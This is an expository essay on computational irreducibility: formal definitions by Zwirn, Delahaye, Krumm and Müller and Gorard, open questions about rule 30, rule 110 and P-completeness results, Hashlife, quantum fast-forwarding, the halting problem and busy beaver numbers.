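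This version fails for yes-or-no questions. It may be very hard to work out whether the centre cell of rule 30 is 1 at step n, but the answer is a single digit, which is never deep. Depth also allows a different shortest program for each n, which brings back the problem of the stored answer. The definition needs to capture how hard it is for one program to find all the states, and no measure of the individual states does that.

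### Speed and path

Another approach is to compare speeds directly and call an automaton irreducible if no program that computes all its rows is faster than simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye added the requirement that computing row n take on the order of n² steps, because the first condition alone would include some automata with trivial behaviour. Under rule 2, for example, a single 1 moves one cell to the left at each step. Simulating n steps takes about n operations, and writing out a row of about n cells takes just as long, so no program is faster than simulation.

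They rejected even this version because it concerns only time. A program might need n² steps to reach row n and still use an unrelated method that never produces anything like the earlier rows. They wanted irreducibility to mean that one has to follow approximately the same path as the system. The time condition is enough to limit prediction, since a forecaster who can't compute the outcome faster than the system gains nothing by using a different method. But Wolfram also makes the stronger claim that the only way to learn the outcome is to trace the steps, and for that claim the path matters.

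Their final definition starts with a program that, for any n, writes out rows 1 to n in order. This is what they mean by simulation. Let T(n) be the time taken by the fastest such program, so that the average time per row is T(n)/n. Another program approximates the simulation if it meets two conditions:

- On its way to row n, it produces pieces of data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in that order.
- A single fixed read-out program can turn each rᵢ into row i in much less than the average time per row.

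An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes all its rows approximates the simulation in this sense.

They use this definition to prove that no program can be faster than simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program M that computes the rows of an irreducible automaton must, by definition, produce data for each earlier row along the way. M can be modified to pause each time such data appear, use the read-out program to write out the row, and then continue. There are n pauses, each much shorter than T(n)/n, so together they add much less than T(n). The modified program writes out all the rows in order, so it is a simulation and takes at least on the order of T(n) steps. The pauses account for only a small part of that time, so M must also take at least on the order of T(n) steps.

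This standard is stricter than Wolfram's 1985 argument can support, because cutting the work from n² to n^1.5 is enough to make an automaton reducible.

### Zwirn's revisions

The 2011 definition allowed the read-out program too little time. If simulating n rows takes about n² steps, or about n steps per row on average, the read-out program had to finish in far fewer than n steps. But row n has 2n + 1 cells, so the program would not have had time to write it out. The simulation of rule 30 with 0s and 1s swapped would have failed the test, because swapping a row back takes on the order of n steps. Taken literally, the definition would have excluded every automaton whose rows keep growing at this rate, including any that truly have no shortcut.

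Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, changed the definition after the logician Serge Grigorieff gave him a counterexample. The read-out program may now take up to a constant multiple of the average time per row of the fastest program of any kind, not just the fastest simulation. It also receives n and i with the data. The main program must write its intermediate results on a separate tape, with a marker before each, so that it is clear what counts as a result. The theorem still holds because the pauses now lengthen the computation by at most a constant factor.

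Zwirn also distinguishes two strengths of irreducibility. If f is strongly irreducible, every program for it has to follow the path for every n. Suppose a function g equals 1 at every even number and takes the successive values of f at the odd numbers. Half of its values are trivial, so g is not strongly irreducible, but it would be odd to call it reducible. Zwirn therefore calls a function irreducible if programs have to follow the path for infinitely many n.

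Zwirn also proved that if each of two functions can be computed quickly from the other, then either both are irreducible or neither is. Swapping an automaton's 0s and 1s, or writing its rows backwards, therefore does not change whether it is irreducible. He avoids the problems Blum discovered by assuming that a fastest program exists, which restricts his theory to functions that have one. Nobody has yet proved that a particular automaton satisfies his definition.

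### Reproducing a process without a time limit

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, kept the requirement about the path and dropped the one about speed. In their thought experiment about free will, a cook named John sometimes makes an omelette with maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. One evening, scientists scan his apartment and have a computer locked in a safe work out what he will make for breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the answer, not on whether it finishes before breakfast. They call a process the computational source of its behaviour if successful predictions typically have to contain a nearly exact copy of it, regardless of how long they take.

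They conjectured that universal machines typically imitate other machines step by step. Textbook universal machines do, but the claim cannot hold for every imitated machine. Suppose a machine computes an enormous prime number and then stops without printing anything. A universal machine could include a test that recognises this machine and stops at once. Adding unused internal states to the prime-computing machine gives infinitely many such exceptions.

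It is even harder to say what counts as containing a copy. The natural proposal is that some simple read-out procedure can extract each state of the imitated machine from the state of the imitating one. Krumm and Müller found that this can go wrong in both directions:

- **A clock.** Take a machine that ignores its input and only counts, adding one mark to its tape at each step. A read-out procedure can look at the input, run the imitated machine for as many steps as there are marks, and report the result. The clock then appears to imitate every machine, although the read-out procedure does all the work. Limiting the procedure's time does not help, because it needs time proportional to the number of marks just to read them, and that is enough to run the imitated machine for the same number of steps.
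- **An encrypted copy.** Take a universal machine that really does imitate others step by step, but scrambles every cell of the imitated work tape except the one in use, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute. No simple read-out procedure can recover the whole tape, even though the machine has gone through every step.

The encrypted copy seems to be a problem for Zwirn and Delahaye's definition too, because the definition covers every program that computes the rows, including very slow ones. Someone could write a correct program for rule 30 that keeps each row scrambled with its own key, which is slow to compute. The read-out program would not have time to unscramble the rows, so rule 30 would not count as irreducible, whether or not it has a shortcut. If this works for every automaton of interest, the theorem is true but applies to none of them. One possible fix is to consider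 only programs that are at least about as fast as simulation, which would exclude the scrambling program because unscrambling and rescrambling every row takes extra time.

Krumm and Müller eventually replaced simplicity with preservation of structure, meaning that a small change in the imitated machine's state should correspond to a small change in the imitating machine's state. The clock fails this test because changing one symbol in the imitated machine can require a completely different input or count. But they could not find a general definition of a small change. The conjecture was still open in 2021, and they kept the question in the title of the final version, *Free Agency and Determinism: Is There a Sensible Definition of Computational Sourcehood?* (2023).

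### Adding up the steps

Gorard (2023), in *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility*, uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how operations combine. He treats a machine's states as points and the computations between them as arrows, each labelled with the number of steps it requires. Suppose getting from state X to state Y takes at least n steps, and getting from Y to Z takes at least m. The combined computation is irreducible if getting from X to Z takes at least n + m steps. If it takes fewer, the difference measures how reducible it is. Formally, a computation is irreducible when the map from computations to time intervals is a functor, meaning that it preserves the way the arrows combine.

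This approach applies to any stretch of a computation, not just to runs from the beginning. Gorard also extends it to systems in which a state can have several possible successors. Such a system can be irreducible because one has to trace all its branches, even if each branch is easy to predict on its own. Neither of the other two approaches covers this.

But Gorard's underlying definition has a serious weakness. He calls the computation of a result from one fixed input reducible if any other Turing machine can produce the result in fewer steps. A machine that already stores the answer can nearly always do this, and the linear speed-up theorem shows that a small saving means little. If the definition instead allows only the original machine, its step counts always add up as long as it never repeats a state, so every such computation is irreducible. The framework needs a rule for which programs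 count as alternatives, and Zwirn and Delahaye worked on this part of the problem.

### What remains a choice

Even a sound definition would leave its users some decisions, such as whether a shortcut has to work in the worst case or only in the typical case. Zwirn's weaker form of irreducibility requires difficulty for infinitely many n, but those n could still be very rare. If a function were hard only when n is a power of ten, a forecaster could answer correctly almost all the time. Defining typical starting states also requires specifying how likely each state is, for example by setting every cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

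A definition must also specify whether it counts total work or elapsed time. A cellular automaton updates all its cells at once, so it reaches row n in n ticks, while a single processor needs about n² operations to simulate it. A method that took n^1.5 operations would be a shortcut by Zwirn and Delahaye's measure, but at one operation per tick it would finish long after the automaton. Conversely, a method might need all n² operations but divide them among so many processors that it finished in far fewer than n ticks, predicting the row well in advance without saving any work.

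Whether a shortcut exists also depends on what one wants to predict. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of air in a room, whose molecules move chaotically while its pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple gas law pV = nRT. It concludes that irreducibility is not absolute and reflects a failure to find the right variables. The example does not support so strong a conclusion, because the gas law does not predict where a particular molecule will be. The exact state and the pressure are different functions of time, and one may have a shortcut when the other has none. Similarly, when rule 30 starts from a single 1, nobody has found a quick way to compute the centre cell at step n, but the leftmost 1 is always n places to the left of the centre.

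## Has any system been proved to have no shortcut?

Nobody has proved that rule 30 has no shortcut. For rule 110, which is universal, theorists can prove that no method predicts every starting row enormously faster than simulation. They can also build artificial automata that no method predicts more than slightly faster than simulation. These proofs concern the hardest cases, and many rules and physical models that look just as complicated turn out to have excellent shortcuts.

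### Rules with a formula

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, which is the same as adding the two neighbours and keeping the remainder after division by 2. Suppose we start from a single 1 and leave the division until the end, so that each cell holds the sum of its two neighbours from the previous step. The numbers are then those of Pascal's triangle. The entry at position x after t steps counts the paths from the centre to x in t moves, each one place left or right. A path with k moves to the right ends at x = 2k − t, and the number of such paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, k). The cell is therefore 1 if C(t, k) is odd and 0 if it is even.

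A nineteenth-century theorem makes the test quick. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every binary digit 1 in k has a 1 above it in t. To find the cell 48,704 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000,000, we take k = (1,000,000 + 48,704)/2 = 524,352 and compare:

```
t = 1,000,000    11110100001001000000
k =   524,352    10000000000001000000
```

In binary, t has a 1 in both places where k does, so the cell is 1. Two places further right, k is 524,353, which ends in a 1 where t has a 0, so that cell is 0. Simulation would have needed about a trillion updates.

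The shortcut also works for any other starting row, because the patterns that grow from separate 1s add together, again keeping only the remainder after division by 2. Since t = 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary, only 2⁷ = 128 values of k pass the test. A cell at step one million therefore depends on just 128 cells of the starting row, and it is 1 if an odd number of those cells are 1.

Rule 150 adds all three cells instead of two. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives a formula for the column next to the centre of the rule's pattern. The cell in row n is 1 when n in binary ends in an odd number of 0s, counting the starting row as row 1. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, rule 150 gives the remainder when p + q + r is divided by 2. Rule 30 differs only by the added term qr, giving the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. This term makes rule 30 non-additive,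 so the shortcuts for rules 90 and 150, which depend on additivity, don't work for it.

But a product does not always make a rule hard. Rule 22 gives the remainder when p + q + r + pqr is divided by 2, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) derives a closed formula for its growth from a single 1. By this formula, for example, the millionth row contains exactly 128 ones. No one knows whether a similar formula exists for rule 30.

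### The rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column that rule 30 produces from a single 1. Does the column ever become periodic? Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in it in the long run? Does finding the column's nth cell take at least on the order of n steps? All three questions were open as of October 2026, according to the project page *Rule 30: One Black Cell* (2026).

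The numerical evidence fits Wolfram's expectations. The column does not become periodic in its first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros. A fair coin could easily produce this excess of about 50,000 ones, since the typical imbalance in a billion tosses is about 32,000.

Erica Jen proved in 1986 that at most one column of Rule 30's pattern can become periodic. The argument for two adjacent columns works from right to left. Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. The left neighbour's value can therefore be worked out from the other two values and the new one. This means that two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, and in turn every column beyond it. If both repeated with some period from step T on, all the columns to their left would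 do the same. But a column n places left of the centre contains only 0s until step n, when the edge of the pattern puts a 1 there. If n is large enough, those 0s last for more than a full period after step T, so the column would have to stay 0 forever, which contradicts the 1 at step n.

This leaves open whether a single column, such as the centre, could become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) rules out the simplest possibility, that a column eventually stops changing. For a column to stay at 0 forever, the row would need infinitely many 1s to its left, which a pattern that starts with finitely many 1s never has. The proof depends on a special feature of rule 30. Under rule 90, a starting row with 1s just to the left and right of the centre keeps the centre at 0 forever. The next case, a column that ends up alternating between two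 values, is still open.

The third question is about a shortcut, and parts of the pattern do have one. Consider the diagonals parallel to the right edge, numbered inwards from 0. Each cell on diagonal m is the previous one, flipped if the neighbouring cell on diagonal m − 1 or m − 2 is 1. If those two diagonals repeat together every P steps, diagonal m repeats every P or 2P steps, depending on whether the flips in one period cancel out. All the periods are therefore powers of 2, and once we know a diagonal's period and the values in its first period, we can find any of its cells by taking a remainder. But the centre cell at step n lies on diagonal n, so each step needs a new diagonal, and the periods soon become very long. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives compact descriptions of diagonals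 that make their cells quick to evaluate, but each description has to be produced first. The paper does not prove a minimum amount of computation for a centre cell.

Researchers have ruled out some very simple shortcuts. Rule 150's formula can be computed by a machine that reads the binary digits of n, starting from the lowest, and needs only a few internal states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows from the first 131,072 cells of the centre column that any such machine for rule 30 needs at least 8,191 states. This result does not rule out larger machines or programs with a working memory. Wolfram points out that almost all known lower bounds of this kind are weak and amount to the time needed to read the digits of n.

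### Universality is not enough

Rule 110 is easier to analyze because it is universal. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides Cook's proof of this into two steps. Cook first showed that a simpler device called a cyclic tag system can be universal, and then that rule 110 can imitate it. A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words that it cycles through. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word to the end.

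In rule 110, stationary structures in the middle of the row hold the string. A repeating pattern on the right sends in the words as moving structures. A stored 1 lets a word through and a stored 0 destroys it. Structures arriving from a repeating pattern on the left fix the accepted symbols in place at the end of the string.

Rule 110's universality does not prove that it has no shortcut, although *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from it that computing a cell requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". A universal automaton's imitation of a Turing machine can be so slow that running the machine directly is much faster. If an automaton needs 2ˢ steps to imitate s steps of a Turing machine, anyone who recognises the encoding can replace a million steps of the automaton with about twenty of the machine.

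Researchers at first thought that rule 110 was exponentially slow at imitating a Turing machine, as Cook notes in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009). They were relying on an older translation of Turing machines into tag systems, which represented a tape of n symbols by a string whose length could grow like 2ⁿ. In 2006, Neary and Woods replaced it with a translation that keeps the string short, so rule 110 needs at most about sᶜ steps to imitate s steps of the machine, for some fixed number c. Running the original machine instead of rule 110 still saves steps, but the saving is only polynomial.

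### What the hierarchy theorem proves

This imitation is fast enough for Wolfram's 1985 argument to apply to rule 110 without any unproved assumption. By the time hierarchy theorem, some yes-or-no problem takes a Turing machine M about 2ⁿ steps on inputs of n digits, and no machine can solve it in 2ⁿ/n² steps. Rule 110 can imitate M's whole run by about step t = 2ᶜⁿ, where c is a constant. Writing t in binary takes only about cn digits, and the encoded starting row also has a short description. The encoding has to fix in advance which cell to read and when, but Neary and Woods's result about predicting a given cell already requires this.

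Suppose a method could always predict rule 110 in at most tᵃ steps, where a is less than 1/c. Applied to this starting row, it would take at most 2ᵃᶜⁿ steps. Since ac is less than 1, this is much less than 2ⁿ/n² for large n, so the method would solve the problem faster than the theorem allows. Therefore, no method can always predict rule 110 in time polynomial in the length of the starting row's description and the number of digits of t. Rule 110 has no shortcut like rule 90's, which works for every starting row.

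How much saving remains possible depends on c. If c were 4, for example, the argument would rule out a method that takes t^0.2 steps but not one that takes t^0.3. With a faster imitation of Turing machines, the argument would rule out more shortcuts, but it cannot rule out all of them unless the imitation is almost as fast as the machine itself.

An automaton can be designed to do that. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes how to imitate a Turing machine in real time, with one cell for each square of the tape and an extra mark for the head's position. Then c = 1, and the same argument shows that no single-tape machine can predict every starting row in about t/(log t)² steps. Simulation takes a single-tape machine on the order of t steps, because only the cells around the head change. So for this automaton, no single-tape machine can be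 faster than simulation by much more than a factor of (log t)² on every starting row.

A single run from a fixed starting row can also be provably hard to predict. We can design an automaton that works through all possible inputs to a hard problem in order of length, spends the same time on each input of a given length, and shows each answer in a marked cell. Suppose each input of length m needs about 2⁹ᵐ steps. The automaton finishes all 2ᵐ of them by about step n = 2¹⁰ᵐ. Because the schedule is fixed, we can quickly calculate when the answer to a particular input will appear. A method that predicted the marked cell in much less than 2⁹ᵐ = n^0.9 steps would therefore solve the problem in fewer steps than it requires. So every method must take about n^0.9 steps for infinitely many n, and we can bring the exponent as close to 1 as we like by choosing problems that need more steps per input.

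So some deterministic systems provably have almost no shortcut, although they are hard to predict because someone built hard problems into them. Rule 30 has no such built-in problem for a proof to use. Proving a lower bound for it would require ruling out every possible fast program. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that complexity theorists know no way to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general except by simulating them.

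### Prediction with many processors

The hierarchy argument applies only when t is exponentially larger than the length of the question. In practice, we more often want to predict a row of n cells for about n steps. Simulation then takes about n² updates, which is polynomial in n, so complexity theorists ask whether many processors working at once could get the answer much sooner than the automaton itself.

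Many processors working in parallel can solve some problems much faster than one processor can. For example, half a million processors can add a million numbers in twenty rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds polynomial in log n, where n is the size of the input. NC is contained in P, the class of problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time. Predicting rule 90 is in NC because it only requires adding selected starting cells.

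Neary and Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. If predicting rule 110 were in NC, the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, then every problem in P would be too. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NC are different. If they are right, a polynomial number of processors cannot predict rule 110 in polylogarithmic time.

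Nobody has proved that P and NC are different. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as P and NC. He also notes that any computation in VP can be rearranged to take only about (log n)² rounds, so massive parallel speedups are always possible in that algebraic setting. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model up to early October, lists no answer to P versus NC either. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether P differs from NC.

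Widely used assumptions of this kind can fail. For more than twenty-five years, researchers derived hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that a standard NP-complete problem with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved it with a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The refutation doesn't bear directly on P versus NC, but is a reason to keep the word "believed" in claims about parallel prediction.

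P-completeness also allows polynomial savings. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* constructs automata built to run slowly, taking nᵏ steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting them is still P-complete for any fixed k, but simulating the Turing machine directly could save most of the work on those runs.

### Sandpiles, magnets and growing clusters

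Physicists have proved similar results for models they study for other reasons. In a sandpile model, each site of a lattice holds some grains. A site with at least as many grains as neighbours topples, giving one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Cristopher Moore and Martin Nilsson showed in 1999 that predicting the final arrangement of grains is P-complete in three or more dimensions.

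Moore and Nilsson built logic circuits in a sandpile model. In three dimensions a site topples when it holds six grains, one for each neighbour, so a line of sites with five grains each works as a wire. One extra grain topples the first site, which topples the next, and so on. Where two wires meet, a site with five grains topples if either signal arrives, which makes it an OR gate, and a site with four grains topples only if both do, which makes it an AND gate. In one dimension, prediction is in NC. Moore and Nilsson left the two-dimensional case open. Anahí Gajardo and Eric Goles later proved that wires of this kind cannot cross on the ordinary square lattice, so the three-dimensional construction does not carry over.

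The Ising model represents a magnet as a lattice of spins that point up or down. At zero temperature a spin never flips if that would raise the energy, so it tends to follow the majority of its neighbours. Moore proved in 1997 that majority-vote automata in three or more dimensions can simulate circuits of AND and OR gates. Predicting them is therefore P-complete, and the result also holds for the Ising model with suitable starting states.

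In diffusion-limited aggregation, particles wander in at random from far away and stick to a growing cluster when they touch it, which produces a branching shape like frost on a window. Jonathan Machta and Raymond Greenlaw treated the random moves as part of the input, making the rest of the process deterministic, and showed that finding the final cluster is P-complete. The order of arrival matters because a particle that sticks early can block the path of a later one.

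Other growth models that look just as sequential are much easier to simulate in parallel. Machta and Greenlaw found methods for several of them that take about (log N)² parallel rounds for a system of size N. One is Eden growth, in which a cluster expands by adding random sites along its edge. Another is invasion percolation, in which one fluid pushes another out of porous rock, always advancing through the weakest available site. Its clusters are fractal, like those of diffusion-limited aggregation. A complicated shape that seems to record a long history may therefore still have a fast parallel shortcut.

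| Model | Predicting it on many processors |
|---|---|
| Sandpile in one dimension | Fast (in NC) |
| Sandpile in two dimensions | Left open by Moore and Nilsson |
| Sandpile in three or more dimensions | P-complete |
| Majority-vote and zero-temperature Ising dynamics in three or more dimensions | P-complete |
| Diffusion-limited aggregation | P-complete |
| Eden growth and invasion percolation | Fast, with a randomised method |

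Parallel computers can speed up even simulations of diffusion-limited aggregation. In 1997 Machta, Greenlaw and Kenneth Moriarty described a method that moves many particles at once, then corrects the cases where they should have interfered with each other. By their analysis, the number of rounds grows as a smaller power of the cluster's width than the number of particles does. P-completeness also describes the worst case. The sandpiles and random walks that encode logic circuits are carefully arranged, and a typical pile or cluster may be easier to predict.

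### Hashlife

A universal automaton can have practical shortcuts for many of its runs. The best-known example is Hashlife, which Bill Gosper published in 1984 for Conway's Game of Life, a universal automaton on a square grid. Influences in Life travel at most one cell per step, so a square block 2ᵏ cells wide determines the state of the central square half its width 2ᵏ⁻² steps later, whatever lies outside the block. Hashlife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same block appears again anywhere on the grid.

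Hashlife then combines stored results for overlapping blocks into the result for a block twice as wide, twice as many steps ahead. If a pattern keeps repeating the same blocks, doubling the number of steps takes only a little extra work. Gosper's glider gun, for example, sends out a small moving pattern every 30 steps, and the work of computing its state after t steps grows roughly with the number of digits in t. In a pattern that looks random, large blocks seldom recur, and Hashlife can be slower than plain simulation because it spends time storing them.

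Looking up stored blocks saves a little computation even for rule 30. A block of 3b cells determines the middle b cells for the next b steps. If b is one sixth of log₂ n, there are about √n possible blocks, so a computer can tabulate them all in advance. Each look-up then replaces about b² updates, and reaching row n takes on the order of n²/(log n)² look-ups instead of n² updates. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's standard, any saving beyond a constant factor is a shortcut, so the choice of machine matters. Unlike ordinary computers, their Turing machines have to move a head to each entry in the table.

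### Fast-forwarding quantum systems

A quantum system's Hamiltonian, which describes its energy, determines how the system's state changes. Simulating the system for a time t on a quantum computer normally takes a number of operations roughly proportional to t. Fast-forwarding means simulating the same time with far fewer operations.

Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders proved in 2007 that no general method can simulate a quantum system while consulting its Hamiltonian a number of times that grows more slowly than the time simulated. Their proof relies on the problem of finding the parity of N hidden bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A quantum computer has to consult the bits at least N/2 times to be certain of the parity. The bits can be encoded in a track with two parallel rails and N links, one for each bit. The rails run straight at a link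 if its bit is 0 and cross if it is 1. A particle that starts on the upper rail therefore ends there if the number of 1s is even and on the lower rail if it is odd. With a suitable Hamiltonian of bounded strength, the particle reaches the end in a time proportional to N. A simulation that consulted the Hamiltonian far fewer than N times would find the parity with fewer than N/2 consultations of the bits, which is impossible.

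This proof needs no unproved assumption, but it bounds the number of times the simulation must query a Hamiltonian that it can read only piece by piece. Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov (2017) studied Hamiltonians with an explicit short description. They showed that if every Hamiltonian in a certain broad class allowed exponential fast-forwarding, quantum computers could efficiently solve even PSPACE-complete problems, which few experts expect. In 2023 Nai-Hui Chia, Kai-Min Chung and colleagues extended the limit to parallel quantum computers. In the query setting, they proved that simulating some Hamiltonians for time t takes a number of successive rounds proportional to t, however many operations happen in each round. Their similar result for explicitly described systems relies on a cryptographic assumption.

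All of these are worst-case results. They establish that each class contains some Hamiltonian that no one can fast-forward, usually one designed to carry out a computation. Many individual Hamiltonians do allow fast-forwarding. A single spin in a constant magnetic field turns at a steady rate, so finding its state at time t takes one multiplication. Atia and Aharonov showed that exponential fast-forwarding is possible when the Hamiltonian is a sum of local terms that commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. It is also possible for electrons that hop between sites without interacting. With n sites, a computer can break their motion into n independent oscillations and advance each by the right angle. Later times require more digits of precision in the frequencies, so the amount of computation grows with log t rather than t. Interactions between the electrons generally destroy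 this decomposition, but that does not prove that a particular interacting material has no other shortcut.

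## Why does the halting problem leave some long-run questions without an answer?

Even a perfect shortcut gives a system's state only at the times we choose. Whether the system will ever enter a certain state is a question about infinitely many times, and for some systems no algorithm answers every such question correctly. The proof concerns computer programs, but it also applies to physical systems that can simulate them.

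### Why no program can test for halting

Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the halting problem. Given any program p and any input x, H always finishes and correctly reports whether p halts on x. Since a program is a piece of text, it can also serve as an input. We can therefore use H to write another program, q, which takes any program p and does the following:

1. It runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input.
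2. If p halts, q goes into an endless loop.
3. If p does not halt, q stops at once.

Suppose q runs on its own text. If q halts, H reports that it halts, which makes q loop forever. If q does not halt, H reports that it does not, which makes q halt. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist, however large or slow.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that this argument does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm can tell whether a given machine will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential halting proof in a 1952 book,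 and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

The theorem is about whether one program, H, can correctly answer the halting question for every program and input. For any single program and input, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, although we may not know which.

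### From programs to physical systems

In physics, the laws are fixed and we can vary only the starting state. A universal machine also has a fixed table of rules, but it can run any program written as data on its tape. Its halting problem is therefore as hard as the general one, so fixed laws alone don't rule out undecidable questions.

To apply the halting problem result to a physical system, we need an encoder, which is a procedure that turns any program and input into a starting state, and a region R of states that the system enters exactly when the program halts. If an algorithm could tell, for every starting state, whether the system ever enters R, we could solve the halting problem by encoding any program and its input and running the algorithm on the resulting state. Since the halting problem can't be solved, no such algorithm can exist.

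The encoder has to be an algorithm that always finishes. Otherwise even a stone would count as a computer. We could define an encoding in which the stone starts on the top shelf if the program halts and on the bottom shelf if it doesn't. Asking whether the stone is on the top shelf would then be equivalent to asking whether the program halts. But the stone computes nothing, and nobody could carry out the encoding without first solving the halting problem.

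A cellular automaton can be designed so that a pattern dies out exactly when a Turing machine halts. The automaton imitates the machine on an endless blank background, with one cell for each square of the tape. When the machine halts, the head sends one signal to the left and another to the right. Each signal blanks the cells it passes and vanishes at the end of the used tape. The head's cell is never blank while the machine runs, so the pattern dies out only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether such patterns die out would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

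Without the two signals, a halted machine would stay on its tape, and no pattern that encodes a machine would ever die out. The question of whether such a pattern dies out would then be trivial, even though the automaton would still be universal. Universality guarantees that some long-run question is undecidable, but not that any given one is.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the difficulty extends beyond halting to properties of the function a program computes, such as giving 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell from a program's text whether that program has it.

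The proof links each such question to the halting problem. We assume a program that never halts lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property.) We then choose a program g that has the property. To find out whether p halts on x, we write a program r that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then runs g on r's own input. If p halts on x, r computes the same function as g, so it has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, r never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

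People often apply the theorem to questions it does not cover, such as what a program will do within a fixed time. Running the program for that long answers those questions.

The undecidability of the halting problem does not extend to every question about how a program behaves as it runs. For example, we can always decide whether a Turing machine's head will ever move more than 100 squares from where it started. Within those 201 squares, a machine with k states and two symbols has only k × 201 × 2²⁰¹ possible configurations. If it runs for more steps than that without leaving or halting, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. This works even for a universal machine. Azadi uses Rice's theorem to extend an undecidability result to any non-trivial "semantic property" of an agent's behaviour, but Rice's theorem is about the functions programs compute, and the behaviour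 in question is which states the agent reaches.

The theorem also doesn't cover single fixed cases, though these can be very hard. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state Turing machine that checks the even numbers greater than 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, and it was still open when the paper was written. Another machine, with 744 states, halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so proving the hypothesis would also prove that this machine never halts.

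### How long would one have to wait?

Running a program can confirm that it halts, but not that it never will. Suppose we could compute a number B(n) such that every program of length n that halts does so within B(n) steps. We could then run any program of that length for B(n) steps, and if it was still going, we would know it would never stop. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such B is computable. Similarly, there is a bound on the time needed to learn the fate of patterns of each size, but no algorithm can compute it for every size. Wolfram's 1985 statement that there is "no upper bound" on this time is therefore not strictly true.

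The best-known version of this bound comes from the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, starting from a blank tape. There are finitely many machines of each size, so S(n) always exists. But as *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes, it grows faster than any computable function.

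| States | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step |
| 2 | 6 steps |
| 3 | 21 steps |
| 4 | 107 steps |
| 5 | 47,176,870 steps |
| 6 | unknown, but more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps |

The five-state value was the first new one in over forty years. Ignoring duplicates left 181,385,789 machines to examine, and Blanchard and colleagues determined whether each one halts, using the proof assistant Coq to check every step of the proof. Showing that a machine halts was easy, since a computer can run 47 million steps in a moment. To show that a machine never halts, they usually looked for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. For example, if a machine in state A on a blank square always moves right and stays in state A, then the configurations with the machine in state A and only blank squares under it and to its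 right form such a set.

The automatic methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Simulating that many steps at a billion per second would take more than 10³⁵ years.

In the six-state bound, 10↑↑b means a tower of b tens, each the exponent of the one below. So 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The bound starts with 10↑↑8, uses that number as the height of a second tower, and uses the value of the second tower as the height of a third. A contributor known as mxdys found the record machine in June 2025, and it still held the record in November 2026, according to *BB(6)*, a page maintained by bbchallenge, the collaboration behind the five-state proof.

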